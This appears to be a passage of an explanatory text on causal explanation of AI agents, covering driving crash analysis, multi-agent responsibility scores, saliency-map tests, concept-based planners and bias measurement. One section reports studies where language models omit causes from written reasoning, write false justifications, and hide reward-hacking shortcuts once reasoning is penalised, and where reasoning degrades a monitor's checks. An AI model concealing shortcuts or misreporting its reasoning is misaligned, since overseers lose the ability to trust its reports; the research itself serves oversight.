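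Even a realistic market simulator has the same limitation as the diabetes simulator. It can show what usually happens when an agent waits an hour to sell, but the trader asked about a particular hour, with its own news and buyers. To answer that question, the simulation must keep the news and buyers the same and change only what other traders would have done differently without the early sale. The records don't show how strongly those traders reacted, so the explanation should give the range of results from simulations that assume several plausible strengths of reaction.

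## Finding the causes of a crash, and explaining several agents at once

Engineers can also use a simulator to find out why an automated car crashed, and they usually have the car's own software to run in it. Failure statistics can't explain a single crash. If a fleet's cars crash twice as often in rain and one of them hits a parked van on a wet evening, it might have hit the van on a dry road too. In King's College London's *Driverless cars are on the rise* (2026), the roboticist Khen Elimelech also distinguishes estimating how likely another failure is from establishing why a car made a specific error. Engineers have a similar problem with fault trees, diagrams of how failures of parts can combine to make a whole system fail, which they normally use to find out what could go wrong. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies Halpern and Pearl's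 theory so that these diagrams can also help to explain a failure that has already happened.

The causes of a crash may occur well before it. A car repeatedly senses part of the road, steers, and then senses the next part from its new position. Steering safely around one obstacle may have moved it to one side, so that it approached a later obstacle at an angle from which it could no longer turn away.

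### Which obstacles were enough

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) traces such chains for a simulated car on a track with round obstacles. A neural network sets the car's speed and steering from lidar scans, which measure distances with a laser. In the causal model, each obstacle is either present or removed, and the shape of the track stays fixed. An explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track, provided that no smaller part of the set does.

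The explanation here is the set of obstacles that were enough to produce the event, whereas the test of actual cause described earlier looks for changes that would have prevented it. If obstacles 2 and 4 forced the car to the left, where it hit obstacle 5, the explanation consists of all three obstacles.

Researchers had previously used this approach on image classifiers, which process a whole image at once. A car observes its surroundings gradually, so Elimelech and colleagues allow an explanation to include only obstacles that the car had observed before it crashed. They also require the rerun to end in the same crash. In one example, they removed an obstacle and the car still crashed, but in a different place, so the remaining obstacles did not explain the original crash. Almost any change alters the car's path slightly, so no explanation would qualify if the path had to be identical.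 They therefore count two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle. An investigator who cares about injuries might need a different rule, such as requiring a similar speed at impact.

### How the search saves simulation runs

The obvious method is to try every combination of observed obstacles, but eleven obstacles already have 2,048 combinations. The researchers' faster method uses responsibility scores to decide what to try first:

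1. Remove random sets of observed obstacles in 100 to 300 simulation runs, and note each set whose removal changes the outcome.
2. Discard any noted set that contains a smaller one. Give each obstacle a score of 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining set it belongs to.
3. Start with an empty track and put the obstacles back one at a time, highest score first, until the original crash happens again.
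4. Try every combination of the obstacles now on the track, and keep the smallest that reproduces the crash.

If the crash returns after seven of eleven obstacles, the program never examines combinations that include any of the other four. That leaves 128 combinations instead of 2,048.

Elimelech and colleagues tested this on 32 simulated crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table shows the median number of simulation runs, including those in step 1.

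| Obstacles | Every combination | Guided, 100 samples | Guided, 200 samples | Guided, 100 samples, no step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 105 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 105 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 109 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 109 |

With 15 obstacles and 200 samples, the guided search needed about 65 per cent fewer runs than trying every combination, and it found equally small explanations. With only 100 samples, it couldn't rank the 15 obstacles well and took longer than trying every combination. With six obstacles, the sampling added more runs than it saved. Skipping step 4 kept the total near 109 runs, but the median explanation for the 15-obstacle crashes then contained 9.5 obstacles instead of 3.

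The saving is "orders of magnitude", as King's College London describes it, only for the version without step 4, and only if the sampling runs are not counted.

### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

Removing obstacles gives a coarse ranking. In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles was enough to avoid it, so all five scored 1, although only three of them were needed to reproduce it. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, therefore move obstacles as well, and change the score to

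$$\frac{1}{1 + d}$$

where $d$ is the size of the smallest change involving that obstacle that avoids the crash. The three obstacles in the explanation now scored 0.90, 0.66 and 0.55, and the other two 0.38 and 0.36. A score of 0.90 corresponds to a distance of about 0.11, and 0.36 to about 1.8, so a small shift of the top-ranked obstacle would have been enough.

The researchers compared the two rankings in two driving simulators, using 100 crashes on each type of track and 10 to 14 obstacles. The new ranking consistently led to an explanation in fewer runs. It requires someone to choose a measure of distance, which is harder when the scene includes pedestrians and traffic lights as well as one kind of obstacle.

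To use either method on a real crash, investigators would have to rebuild the scene in a simulator and run the same version of the software, but the event recorders that the law requires don't store enough information for this. Both methods also assume that only the surroundings vary, so an unchanged rerun always ends in the same crash. That assumption would be false if a sensor had briefly failed.

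### When other drivers are part of the scene

Unlike a traffic cone, another driver moves, and their behaviour depends on where they are going and on what the car does. If investigators remove one vehicle and let the others follow their recorded paths, they ignore how those drivers would have reacted, as an analyst would by replaying a stock exchange's orders without the reactions of other traders. Investigators need a model of how the other drivers might have behaved, and the result is usually a ranking of causes across many simulations.

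Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, built such a method, called CEMA. It works as follows:

1. Rewind the scene to a moment before the action in question.
2. Simulate 100 ways in which the scene could have continued. For each one, draw a destination and a path for every other vehicle from a prediction based on its behaviour so far, and let the car plan again.
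3. Record whether the car takes the action, and what rewards it earns.
4. To find the goals behind the action, compare the average of each part of the reward, such as journey time, in simulations with and without the action.
5. To find the causes in the traffic, fit a logistic regression that predicts the action from facts such as "vehicle 1 slows down", and rank these facts by their weights.
6. Turn the top-ranked causes into a sentence using fixed grammatical rules.

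In one scenario, another vehicle cut in front of the car and slowed down, and the car changed lanes. CEMA's explanation was that changing lanes would shorten the journey. Its reply to a follow-up question gave the other vehicle's lower speed as the reason, and then that vehicle's upcoming right turn.

These rankings are weaker evidence of causes than they may seem. Step 4 measures what the action achieves, but it doesn't test whether the car would still change lanes if the importance of journey time changed. Step 5 measures a correlation, and whether another vehicle is "slower than us" depends partly on the car's own speed, which the lane change may have altered. Gyevnar and colleagues reduce this problem by analysing the time before the action separately.

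In four simulated scenarios, the causes CEMA found agreed with explanations by experts, two of whom were CEMA developers. CEMA still found the main causes when the researchers added traffic, up to 20 vehicles in one scenario. The researchers also asked 54 people to explain the car's behaviour, and 200 others to rate CEMA's explanations alongside the best human ones. CEMA's explanations scored 0.16 points higher on a five-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant. When CEMA's explanations were not labelled as CEMA's, the difference was 0.22 points and significant. People trusted automated vehicles slightly more after reading the explanations, but their trust remained low.

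A later system, AXIS, has a language model choose which simulations to run, for example by removing a vehicle or making it turn. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, tested it with five language models on ten driving scenarios. Another language model rated the AXIS explanations 8 to 18 per cent more correct than explanations without simulations. But the researchers used the same grader's scores to pick the best of up to ten drafts and reported that one, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts. For three of the five models, the AXIS explanations also made the grader worse at predicting the car's next action.

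CEMA and AXIS were tested in simulated traffic. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) instead uses three driving datasets to assess explanations of interacting vehicles.

### Effects that pass through other agents

An action can change an outcome mainly by changing what other agents do next. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, separate this effect from the action's effect on the situation itself. In their simulated example, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. At one step, the clinician accepts the assistant's advice to use mechanical ventilation. The researchers estimate that overriding the advice and giving vasopressors would have had an 82 per cent chance of leading to success.

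To split this effect, they have the clinician and the assistant make the same later decisions as they would have made after the override, but remove the override's own influence on the patient. The probability of success is then about 37 per cent. The other 45 percentage points come from the change in the patient's condition. Nearly half the benefit would therefore have come from better decisions later, so explaining the failure only by what ventilation did to the patient would be misleading.

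The split depends on the order of the calculation. If the calculation starts with the patient's condition and keeps all later decisions as they were, the two parts may not add up to the total. The 82 per cent figure also depends on an assumption about chance that no data can confirm, as do the other counterfactuals for single patients.

### How a policy can reduce its own share

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* divides responsibility among agents, starting from a version of Chockler and Halpern's score:

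$$\rho = \frac{m}{k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of actions that must change or stay fixed to avoid the outcome, and $m$ is the number of those that belong to the agent and form part of the cause. If there are several causes, the agent gets the highest of its scores across them.

This rule has the perverse effect of giving a more determined agent a lower responsibility score. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a glass of water, poisons it at the first, and the victim dies. If the assassin would never have used the second chance, only one action has to change and the score is 1. If the assassin would have tried again after missing the first chance, both attempts must be stopped and the score is 1/2. In the same way, a car that cuts in front of another would halve its score if its policy were to try again whenever something prevented the first attempt.

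The paper corrects this by not counting in $k$ any extra actions of the agent's own that must be blocked. Both assassins then score 1. The paper also replaces the highest score with a weighted average over all the causes of the outcome. Causes that involve none of the agent's actions count as zero. An agent that took part in more of the causes had more power over the outcome, so it usually gets a higher score.

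How agents react to each other affects which of them counts as a cause. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who is watching poisons the wine instead. Halpern's 2015 definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because an antidote in the wine would have worked if the poison had stayed there. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water. The paper's definition considers what each agent knew when it acted, and counts only the assassin's choice as a cause.

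These choices can greatly change the result. In a card game between two teams, the researchers analysed a five-round draw and found 19 ways one team could have won with minimal changes. As they took more of this information into account, most of the responsibility moved from one team member to the other. The calculations also assume that every agent's policy is known, which is unrealistic for human drivers.

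### One collision with two sufficient causes

An automated car comes round a bend and finds a stopped lorry in its lane. It is too close to stop, so it can avoid the lorry only by swerving into the next lane. The car detects the lorry too late to swerve. Another driver, however, has just moved into the next lane, so the car couldn't have swerved even if it had detected the lorry at once. (This example is invented.)

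Neither fact passes the but-for test, as with the car that braked for both an obstacle and a red light. The formal definitions still give each fact a responsibility of 1/2, although in Halpern's 2015 version the two are a joint cause. Most people would agree that the collision had a cause, even though the manufacturer and the other driver could each truthfully say that it would have happened anyway.

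But many people would add that the lane change made no difference here, because the car never tried to swerve. Whether the formal test gives the same result depends on the model. Suppose we add a variable for whether the other driver blocked an attempted swerve. No swerve was blocked, and the 2015 definition allows us to hold that fact fixed. Earlier detection would then have led to a successful swerve, so late detection is a cause by itself. The lane change is no longer a cause, because the car would have hit the lorry even with an empty lane beside it. Elimelech and colleagues describe the standard example of this structure, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and only the throw that hits it first is a cause of its breaking.

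The answer also depends on whether we are explaining the crash or the passenger's death. If earlier detection would have let the car brake enough for the passenger to survive the impact, then late detection caused the death even under the but-for test.

| Event and model | Late detection | Lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, with only the two facts | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Collision, with a variable for a blocked swerve | 1/2 | 0 |
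| Death, if a slower impact was survivable | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, late detection still scores only 1/2 because one other fact has to be held in place.

### Causes, fault and liability

None of these scores depends on whether the other driver signalled, checked the mirror or was drunk. A lawful lane change can be a cause of a crash without being anyone's fault, and driving with an expired licence breaks a rule but may have had no effect on the crash.

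*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) separates causation from culpability in a system for investigating accidents among robots and AI agents. Following the law of negligence, its reports cover which duties applied, who breached them, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm resulted. The paper shows that a causal score alone would be unsafe, because a malicious agent could adopt a policy of doing harm only when an innocent agent sends a certain message. That message would then be a genuine cause of the harm, with a score of 1. Audita therefore finds an agent culpable only if the agent also breached a duty of its own.

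Lawyers have long had a test, called NESS, for collisions with two sufficient causes. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Du and Chen prove that their causal test matches NESS in "monotone" models, where, roughly, adding another contributing cause can never prevent the harm. But their scores don't necessarily add up to 1, so a court can't use them directly to divide the damages.

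*Formal Liability Apportionment in Autonomous Systems* proposes a way to allocate liability from a structural causal model, with results close to Shapley values. Shapley values add up to the total, but if the model contains only the two facts, they would assign half of the collision with the lorry to the other driver even if the lane change was lawful. People can also be liable without being at fault. In Germany, for example, a vehicle's keeper is generally liable for injuries the vehicle causes even if nobody was careless, so the keeper of the automated car might have to pay regardless of the car's responsibility score.

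## Whether an explanation is true of the agent

Before a court relies on a carmaker's explanation of a collision, someone should check that it is true of the software that was driving, because an explanation can sound reasonable and still be false. Suppose the agent that gives higher doses in the ward for the sickest patients comes with software that explains each dose with "because blood pressure was low". Doctors would probably believe this explanation even if the agent had based the dose on the ward.

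An engineer can find out by changing the named cause and rerunning the agent, for example by raising the blood pressure to normal in 200 recorded states in which the agent gave a high dose. If the dose falls in 180 of them, the explanation is true for those patients. If it falls in only 12, but moving the patient to another ward lowers it in 170, the explanation is false for most of them. (The numbers are invented.)

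Changing one fact may leave the dose unchanged even if that fact is a cause, because low blood pressure and the ward might each be enough for a high dose, just as the obstacle and the red light were each enough to make the car brake. The engineer should therefore also try changing both together. Some explanations, such as "the agent misjudged the patient", can't fail the test because they don't predict what would happen if any particular fact were different.

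### Saliency maps put to the test

Saliency maps have led researchers to make many claims without testing them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that used such maps as evidence. Only three came with more direct experimental evidence. One of the others was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, which would be hard to disprove by experiment. Atrey and colleagues recommend that a claim specify which objects are salient, what the agent has learned about them, and what behaviour results.

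The researchers tested three claims of their own in two Atari games. They used Toybox, a version of the games that let them change the game itself, for example by moving a brick. Most saliency maps come from blurring or masking pixels, which creates images that the game would never produce.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers. Saliency maps often light up around the tunnel, which seems to show that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright region should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel sideways, and in another test moved the ball and paddle too. How brightly the map lit up depended on where the tunnel was on the screen.

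In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random values. The agent then earned less reward, usually because it died early, so the displayed score influenced its play. But the saliency of the score followed almost the same pattern whether the agent's play suffered a little or a lot. Moving enemies closer to the player or farther away made almost no difference to their saliency, contrary to the third claim, that enemies become more salient as they approach.

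The score example shows why the researchers call saliency maps an exploratory tool. The map highlighted something that affected the agent, but it couldn't show how the agent used it. The study used only one training algorithm and two games, and in the tunnel and enemy tests it measured changes in the map rather than in the agent's actions. An agent might still aim at a tunnel that the map no longer highlights. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the maps than against the claims about the agents.

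Tobias Huber, Benedikt Limmer and Elisabeth André later ran a different check on five kinds of saliency map for Atari agents, scrambling parts of the agent's network to see whether the maps changed. Scrambling the output layer, which produces the values of the actions, barely changed one popular kind of map, so that kind hardly depends on those values and can't explain why the agent chose a particular action.

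### Reasons that a language model writes

Large language models, which are neural networks that generate text, now work as agents that write code and operate other software, and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. Such a model usually writes out its reasoning in plain words, called a chain of thought, before it acts. This text is itself an output of the policy and may leave out things that influenced the action, so it may not fully explain the action.

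*IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, describes how researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what caused its answer. In April 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions and picked out the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Because they knew the hint was a cause in these cases, they only had to check whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the hint.

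Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. The 25 per cent figure therefore probably understates how often the reasoning reflects what the model computed. But a regulator checking whether a lender's agent used a forbidden factor needs the text to mention that factor, so this kind of figure is the relevant one for that purpose.

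Training can make the omissions worse. As part of its safety work on one of its language models, Google examined a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts had also reached the written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). A shortcut means earning reward in a way the developers didn't intend, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

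If those signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. An engineer who read only the reasoning would have seen the mentioned shortcuts fall from 89 to 80 and concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the words stayed about as frequent as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. This was a small run and not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ in other models.

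Cheng (2026) quotes these results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* and points out that Gemini models can control what they write in their reasoning better than OpenAI's models can. A model with more control could presumably leave a shortcut out of its reasoning more easily if training rewarded that.

Written reasoning can also mislead whoever is checking the agent. According to Exame, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a simulated exercise in which one OpenAI model looked for violations in the records of another. The checking model missed 19 per cent of the violations when it had only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also had the full reasoning. OpenAI has not published how many records were in this comparison or why the checking got worse. In other tests, the reasoning helped to reveal problems that the actions alone did not.

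An auditor can treat an agent's written reasons as hypotheses and test them. If an agent writes that it refused a loan because of an unpaid bill, the auditor can remove the bill from the application and run the agent again. Language models often give different answers to the same input, so one rerun isn't enough. If the agent refuses the loan in 18 of 20 runs with the bill and 17 of 20 without it, there is little evidence that the bill mattered.

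### CW-Net: sending the decision through concepts

Another approach is to build the explanation into the policy, so that the decision has to pass through it. The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), developed by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the autonomous driving company Motional, does this for driverless cars. The preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) first described it, and *Nature* published the final version in September 2026.

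The kind of planner they used turns sensor data into an internal summary, a long list of numbers. It then scores a set of possible trajectories, and the car follows the best-scoring one. Motional had earlier trained such a planner, DriveIRL, by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from recordings of human drivers instead of having developers write one.

CW-Net inserts a concept layer between the summary and the scoring. Each unit in this layer estimates the probability of a particular concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The final stage must score the trajectories using these estimates, and a display in the car shows the same estimates.

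A simplified version with two concepts and invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{making progress} - 5 \times \text{approaching stopped vehicle}$$

| Trajectory | Making progress | Approaching stopped vehicle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.9 | 0.8 | −2.2 |
| Stop | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The car stops, but if an engineer sets the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero for both trajectories, driving on scores 1.8 and stopping scores 0.2, so the car drives on. The concept therefore caused the stop. An engineer cannot run this test on a display that only describes the planner from outside, because changing a number on the display would not affect the car.

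To train CW-Net, the researchers keep the original planner's internal numbers fixed and train only the new parts, which learn to recognise the concepts and to imitate the planner's choices. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the training data contained 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. In the 2024 version, CW-Net chose the same trajectory as the original planner 94 to 95 per cent of the time. Momchil Tomov, who works at Motional and helped to lead the research, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that CW-Net's driving performance was within 1 per cent of that of leading algorithms.

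### The cone, the cyclist and the drivers

The researchers installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and tested it on a private track with a safety driver. The car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped, which ruled out the driver's explanation. This was the same kind of test as changing a state factor and rerunning the policy, but with a physical car. It didn't by itself prove that the stopped-vehicle concept was responsible, though the network's design makes that likely.

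In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, but the display showed a low value for "close to cyclist", and the driver became more cautious. The researchers later found that a separate emergency system had been braking the car. The car's sensors had detected the cyclist, but this experimental planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists, and it chose trajectories that would have led to a collision.

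The cyclist case is the best evidence that CW-Net is useful, because the car's behaviour alone gave a false impression of the planner. It also shows a limit of the method, which explains the planner but not any other system that can brake the car. No concept triggered the braking in this case, although Tomov writes that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it". A third case, involving a parked car, used a post-hoc variant of the method, so it can't support the claim that the concepts drive the decision.

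The researchers also tested whether the explanations helped people predict what the car would do. The 2024 preprint included an online study with 120 participants. The Rundown newsletter's account of the published version, *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, describes two online studies. One had 39 participants, including nine experts from Motional. The other compared the concept explanations with information about speed and steering, and had 99 participants after the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks. People who received the explanations predicted the car's behaviour better, including during surprising events.

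These studies used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, and in the larger study's recordings a person was driving the car. The participants watched a screen and didn't have to take over from a car in traffic. According to The Rundown, the researchers describe CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner in a limited number of situations, and report that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. A safety driver with a second or two to react may not have that time, and nobody has shown that the explanations prevent crashes.

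### When an active concept has no effect

CW-Net's decision has to pass through the concept layer as a whole, but a driver looks at the concepts with high values and assumes that those are the reasons. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, object that this doesn't follow. Their example is a car whose "passenger pickup" concept is active while it does something for an unrelated reason. If the final stage gives that concept no weight, the display will be correct about the scene and wrong about the decision. (Julie Shah of MIT led the work on CW-Net with Tomov and is also an author of this criticism.)

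To measure how much each concept matters, Rountree and colleagues use mediation analysis, which divides a cause's effect among the routes through which it acts. Suppose an exercise programme lowers blood pressure by 10 mmHg, but would lower it by only 6 if people's weight stayed the same. Weight loss is then a mediator that accounts for 4 of the 10. In a neural network, the input is the cause, the concepts are the mediators and the action is the effect. Engineers can set a concept to any value and run the rest of the network, whereas doctors can't hold a patient's weight fixed during an exercise programme and have to rely on assumptions about what would have happened.

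The researchers also propose the Causal Concept Wrapper Network, or CCW-Net. It represents each concept $j$ by a vector, $M_j$, which is a list of numbers, instead of by a single number. The vector's length shows whether the concept is present, and its direction shows which form the concept takes, so two left turns can have different vectors. The network learns to give absent concepts a vector close to zero, and a zero vector adds nothing to the action.

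Let $h$ be the final stage, $M$ the full set of concept vectors, and $h(\mathbf{0})$ the output when every concept is switched off. Switching on concept $j$ alone changes the output by

$$\Delta_j = h(M_j \text{ alone}) - h(\mathbf{0})$$

Besides imitating the original policy and recognising the concepts, CCW-Net learns to satisfy three conditions:

- **Necessity:** switching on a concept that is absent should leave the output unchanged.
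- **Sufficiency:** the concepts that are present should be enough to produce the correct action $Y$, so that $h(\mathbf{0}) + \sum_{j\ \text{present}} \Delta_j = Y$.
- **Independence:** the separate contributions should add up to the total, so that $h(M) - h(\mathbf{0}) = \sum_j \Delta_j$.

Suppose an aircraft's output is 0 with every concept switched off, "climb" alone raises the nose by 3 degrees, and "lead pursuit" alone raises it by 1. If both are present, independence requires the output to be 4 degrees, and sufficiency requires that the expert would also have raised the nose by 4 degrees. Necessity requires the output to stay at 4 degrees if an engineer switches on "dive". The recorded situation doesn't contain a "dive" vector, so a second network supplies a realistic one. The researchers also add an optional condition that each concept present must contribute at least an equal share,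 because otherwise "climb" could produce the whole output.

The necessity condition makes sense for "dive", which contradicts "climb", but not for every concept. If "close to pedestrian" is absent and an engineer switches it on, a good driving policy should brake. Taken literally, the condition would train the car to keep going. To use the method for hazards, a developer would have to restrict the condition to irrelevant concepts.

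### Results in the air and on a race track

Rountree and colleagues tested the designs in two simulators. In one, a policy trained by reinforcement learning flies an aircraft that follows another through a series of manoeuvres. The concepts are "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive", and two are always present. In the other, a car drives round a track, and exactly one of "left", "right" and "straight" is present.

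To measure a concept's effect, the researchers take two groups of recorded situations that differ in one concept, such as climbing in one group and diving in the other. They switch the concept vectors one at a time from one group's version to the other's and record how much each switch changes the output. They average the results over every possible order of switching, as in a Shapley value. The table shows how much of the total effect passed through concepts that were present.

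| | Aircraft | Car |
|---|---|---|
| CCW-Net | 94.5% | 89.8% |
| CCW-Net, trained without the causal conditions | 88.1% | 87.5% |
| CW-Net | 50.0% | 33.1% |
| Equal effect from every concept | 50% | 33% |

CW-Net recognised the concepts correctly at least 90 per cent of the time in both simulators, but the concepts present influenced its actions no more than absent ones did. Accurate labels are therefore poor evidence of what drove the action. Most of CCW-Net's advantage comes from its design, in which absent concepts contribute almost nothing. The causal conditions added about six percentage points for the aircraft, but the difference for the car was within the margin of error.

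The car's result was also weaker on bends than on average. On straight stretches, 98 per cent of the effect passed through "straight", but on bends only about 75 per cent passed through "left" or "right". Most of the rest came from "straight", even though it was absent on bends. Telling a passenger that the car steered because of a left-hand bend would therefore give about three quarters of the explanation.

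These figures are for versions of CW-Net trained in the two simulators, and nobody has published the same measurement for the version in Motional's robotaxi. The robotaxi version's explanations are faithful in the sense that every choice of trajectory passes through the concept layer, but it is still unknown whether the concepts with high values are the ones that affect the choice. A low score on this measure isn't always a fault, because the absence of a concept can also be a reason. For example, a car may drive on because there is no stopped vehicle ahead. A display that draws attention only to high values hides such reasons, and an engineer could correct that fault by showing how much each concept contributed to the chosen trajectory.

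### Chosen concepts, hidden information and imitation

People choose the concepts, and the network can't explain a decision with one that isn't on the list. The cyclist case depended on someone having included "close to cyclist" for a planner that received no information about cyclists. Without it, the display would have given no hint of the problem. When Rountree and colleagues removed one of the four aircraft concepts, the share of the effect passing through the concepts present fell from 97 per cent to between 80 and 95, depending on which one they removed. (The starting figure differs slightly from the one in the table because it comes from a separate set of tests.)

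Their concepts also avoid the hardest part of the problem, because "left", "right", "climb" and "dive" nearly describe the action itself. "The car steered left because of the concept *left*" may be perfectly faithful, but a passenger would want to know about the bend or obstacle that led to the turn.

Someone also has to label the concepts, and wrong labels do more harm than missing ones. The share fell by just four points when only 10 per cent of the aircraft data had labels, but it fell from 97 to 72 per cent when 10 per cent of the data had wrong labels, even though the network still recognised concepts almost as accurately. Real traffic is harder to label than simulator data. In the 2024 version of CW-Net, the F1 score for recognising concepts was only 0.31. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if the network misses many true cases or reports many false ones.

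A poor score casts doubt on what a concept's number represents. Near the traffic cone, the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" was active although no stopped vehicle was in sight. Tomov describes this as a hallucination that came from the training data. The unit may instead have learned to respond to something else that often appears with stopped vehicles in the recordings, which would make its name misleading.

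A concept can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest. Even a single number can do this, for example if 0.71 has come to mean a stopped vehicle on the left and 0.74 one on the right. A vector of 16 numbers, which CCW-Net used for the aircraft, can carry far more. Some of this is deliberate, because the vector's direction is supposed to show how the concept applies. But the training doesn't prevent the vector for "lead pursuit" from also encoding the aircraft's fuel level if that helps to predict the right action, and an explanation that cited only "lead pursuit" would then be incomplete.

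An engineer can look for hidden information by replacing a concept's vector with one from another situation where the same concept is present, and checking whether the agent's action changes. A large change means that the concept's name leaves out something important. The engineer would then have to find out what, perhaps by comparing vectors from situations that differ in only one respect.

Rountree and colleagues claim only to show how the concepts affect the action, not what in the input produced the concepts. A passenger who asks why the car braked usually wants to know about both steps. To show that the car braked for a cyclist, an engineer would need to remove the cyclist from the scene and find that the value of "close to cyclist" falls and the car no longer brakes.

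Finally, a wrapped policy is an imperfect copy of the original. CW-Net chose a different trajectory from the original planner in 5 to 6 per cent of cases. Many of these differences may be trivial, such as stopping half a metre later, but the percentage doesn't show whether any involve important decisions. On the race track, CCW-Net was a less accurate copy than CW-Net. The mean squared error of its steering, throttle and brake was 0.042, about 28 times CW-Net's, although both completed the course.

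If the wrapped policy drives the car, the explanation concerns the network that made the decision. But the company has to repeat its safety tests, because it ran the earlier ones on a different policy. If the original policy drives the car and the wrapper only supplies explanations, the wrapper is a post-hoc method, with the same weakness as a decision tree trained to imitate a network. An investigator should therefore ask which policy was driving when the car crashed.

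## Using causal questions to find bias in a policy

A faithful explanation can still leave a bias hidden. Suppose a lender truthfully tells a customer that their credit limit would have been $500 higher in another neighbourhood. The customer can't tell from this whether the policy disadvantages people of their race, because that depends on the racial makeup of the neighbourhoods.

### A credit-limit example

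Suppose the policy sets limits by income and adds $500 in one neighbourhood, where 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B live. The two groups have equal incomes, and the policy does not receive group membership as an input. The addition raises the average limit by $400 for group A and $100 for group B, so the average gap is $300.

A causal graph can show three routes by which group membership might affect the limit:

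- directly: group → limit
- through a proxy: group → neighbourhood → limit
- through a factor that people judge relevant: group → income → limit

The direct route is closed because the policy doesn't receive the group, and the income route contributes nothing because incomes are equal. To measure the neighbourhood route, we give members of group B the neighbourhoods of group A and change nothing else. If $L(g, n, i)$ is the limit for group $g$, neighbourhood $n$ and income $i$, then

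$$\mathbb{E}[L(B, n_A, i_B)] - \mathbb{E}[L(B, n_B, i_B)] = 500 \times 0.8 - 500 \times 0.2 = 300$$

This is a path-specific effect, the part of a cause's effect that occurs through a chosen causal path. Here, the path through neighbourhood accounts for the whole gap.

Now suppose the lender notices the gap and offsets it by subtracting $300 from the limit of everyone in group A.

| Route | Neighbourhood bonus only | Bonus with offset |
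|---|---|---|
| Direct | $0 | −$300 |
| Through neighbourhood | +$300 | +$300 |
| Through income | $0 | $0 |
| **Average gap, A minus B** | **+$300** | **$0** |

The average limits are now equal, but a member of group A gets $300 less than a member of group B with the same income and neighbourhood. Unequal averages wouldn't show whether the policy is biased either. If group A earned more, part of the gap would come through income, which many people would accept as a reason for a higher limit.

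The direct and indirect parts of a gap don't always add up to the whole, and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) warns that direct and indirect discrimination may have no linear connection. Suppose the lender pays the bonus only to members of group A who live in the neighbourhood, and the gap in average limits is $400. If group B's members changed only their group, their average limit would rise by $100. If they changed only their neighbourhoods, it would not rise. The other $300 appears only when both change.

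### What feature attribution reports

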